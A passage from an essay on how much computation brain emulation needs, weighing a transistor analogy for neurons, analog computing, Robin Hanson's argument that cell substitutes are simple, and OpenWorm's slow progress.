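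The other participant doubted that a neuron could be reduced to a leaky integrate-and-fire unit the way a transistor can be reduced to a switch. One worry was that small errors in each neuron might add up across billions of them. The participant proposed starting with about ten cells grown in a dish, measuring everything about them and trying to reproduce their behaviour. If simple neuron models failed, researchers could test whether more accurate ones worked.

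The first participant compared such a clump of cells to transistors and batteries shaken together in a bowl and soldered wherever they touched. Predicting how that circuit behaves would require the full physics of each part, because nobody had arranged the parts so that only the transistors' switching mattered. A neuron model could therefore fail to predict the clump's behaviour and still be good enough for a brain.

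This is a strong reply to the proposed experiment, but the analogy has a weakness. Transistors behave like switches in digital chips because engineers design the circuits so that only the on and off states matter. An analog circuit can compute with the same transistor's continuous response, and there the switch model fails. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has compared the two kinds of circuit, on how much analog hardware can gain from its physics. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes a single wire if currents represent them, while a digital circuit needs many transistors. If neurons' other properties were useful, we have no reason to expect that neurons evolved to act like digital switches. The analogy shows that a complicated part can have a simple job, but only knowledge of the brain's circuits could show that neurons have one.

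The participants also had different goals. The defender of the transistor analogy wanted to understand the brain's algorithm and run it in whatever form suited the hardware. The other hoped for an emulation that would preserve a particular person, and was reluctant to merge groups of neurons into simpler blocks even if the result behaved the same. A model that only reproduces how the brain performs tasks may leave out too much for that purpose.

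### Whether cells are easier to replace than brains

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson considers how hard it is to build a substitute for a brain. Ordinary AI needs algorithms that can replace almost everything useful a brain does, while brain emulation needs only models that can replace what cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal states and send signals out. The models can ignore the machinery that cells use to reproduce or defend themselves.

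A brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, but the best substitute for a brain could be simpler than the best substitutes for its cells. Hanson argues that this would require an unlikely combination. Intelligence would have to be simple enough for people to find a much simpler design than evolution did, yet evolution's design would have to rely on cells so complex that no clever model could simplify them much.

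Hanson thinks this combination is unlikely. In the parts of the brain that people have been able to emulate, such as the early stages of sight and hearing, cells seem to him to do something simple. Most cells in other organs also do something fairly simple for the body. But the whole brain handles a very wide range of tasks, and a system that does all of them may be complex even if each task is simple.

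Hanson's argument supports low compute requirements for neurons, but the evidence from sensory areas has the same selection problem as the locust example. A commenter on his post, who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks, said the lab had found networks simpler to model than detailed individual neurons. Those networks used simplified neurons, so the comment doesn't directly contradict Hanson, who claims only that adequate substitutes for cells will be simple.

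Ordinary AI has advanced faster than brain emulation since Hanson wrote. Artificial systems could then do only a small range of human tasks, and they can now do far more without copying neurons. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. Carlsmith found that computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle to simulating the worm, so the slow progress doesn't show that neurons need a lot of computation. A neuron could have a simple function and still be hard to replace, because the people building the substitute don't know what that function is.
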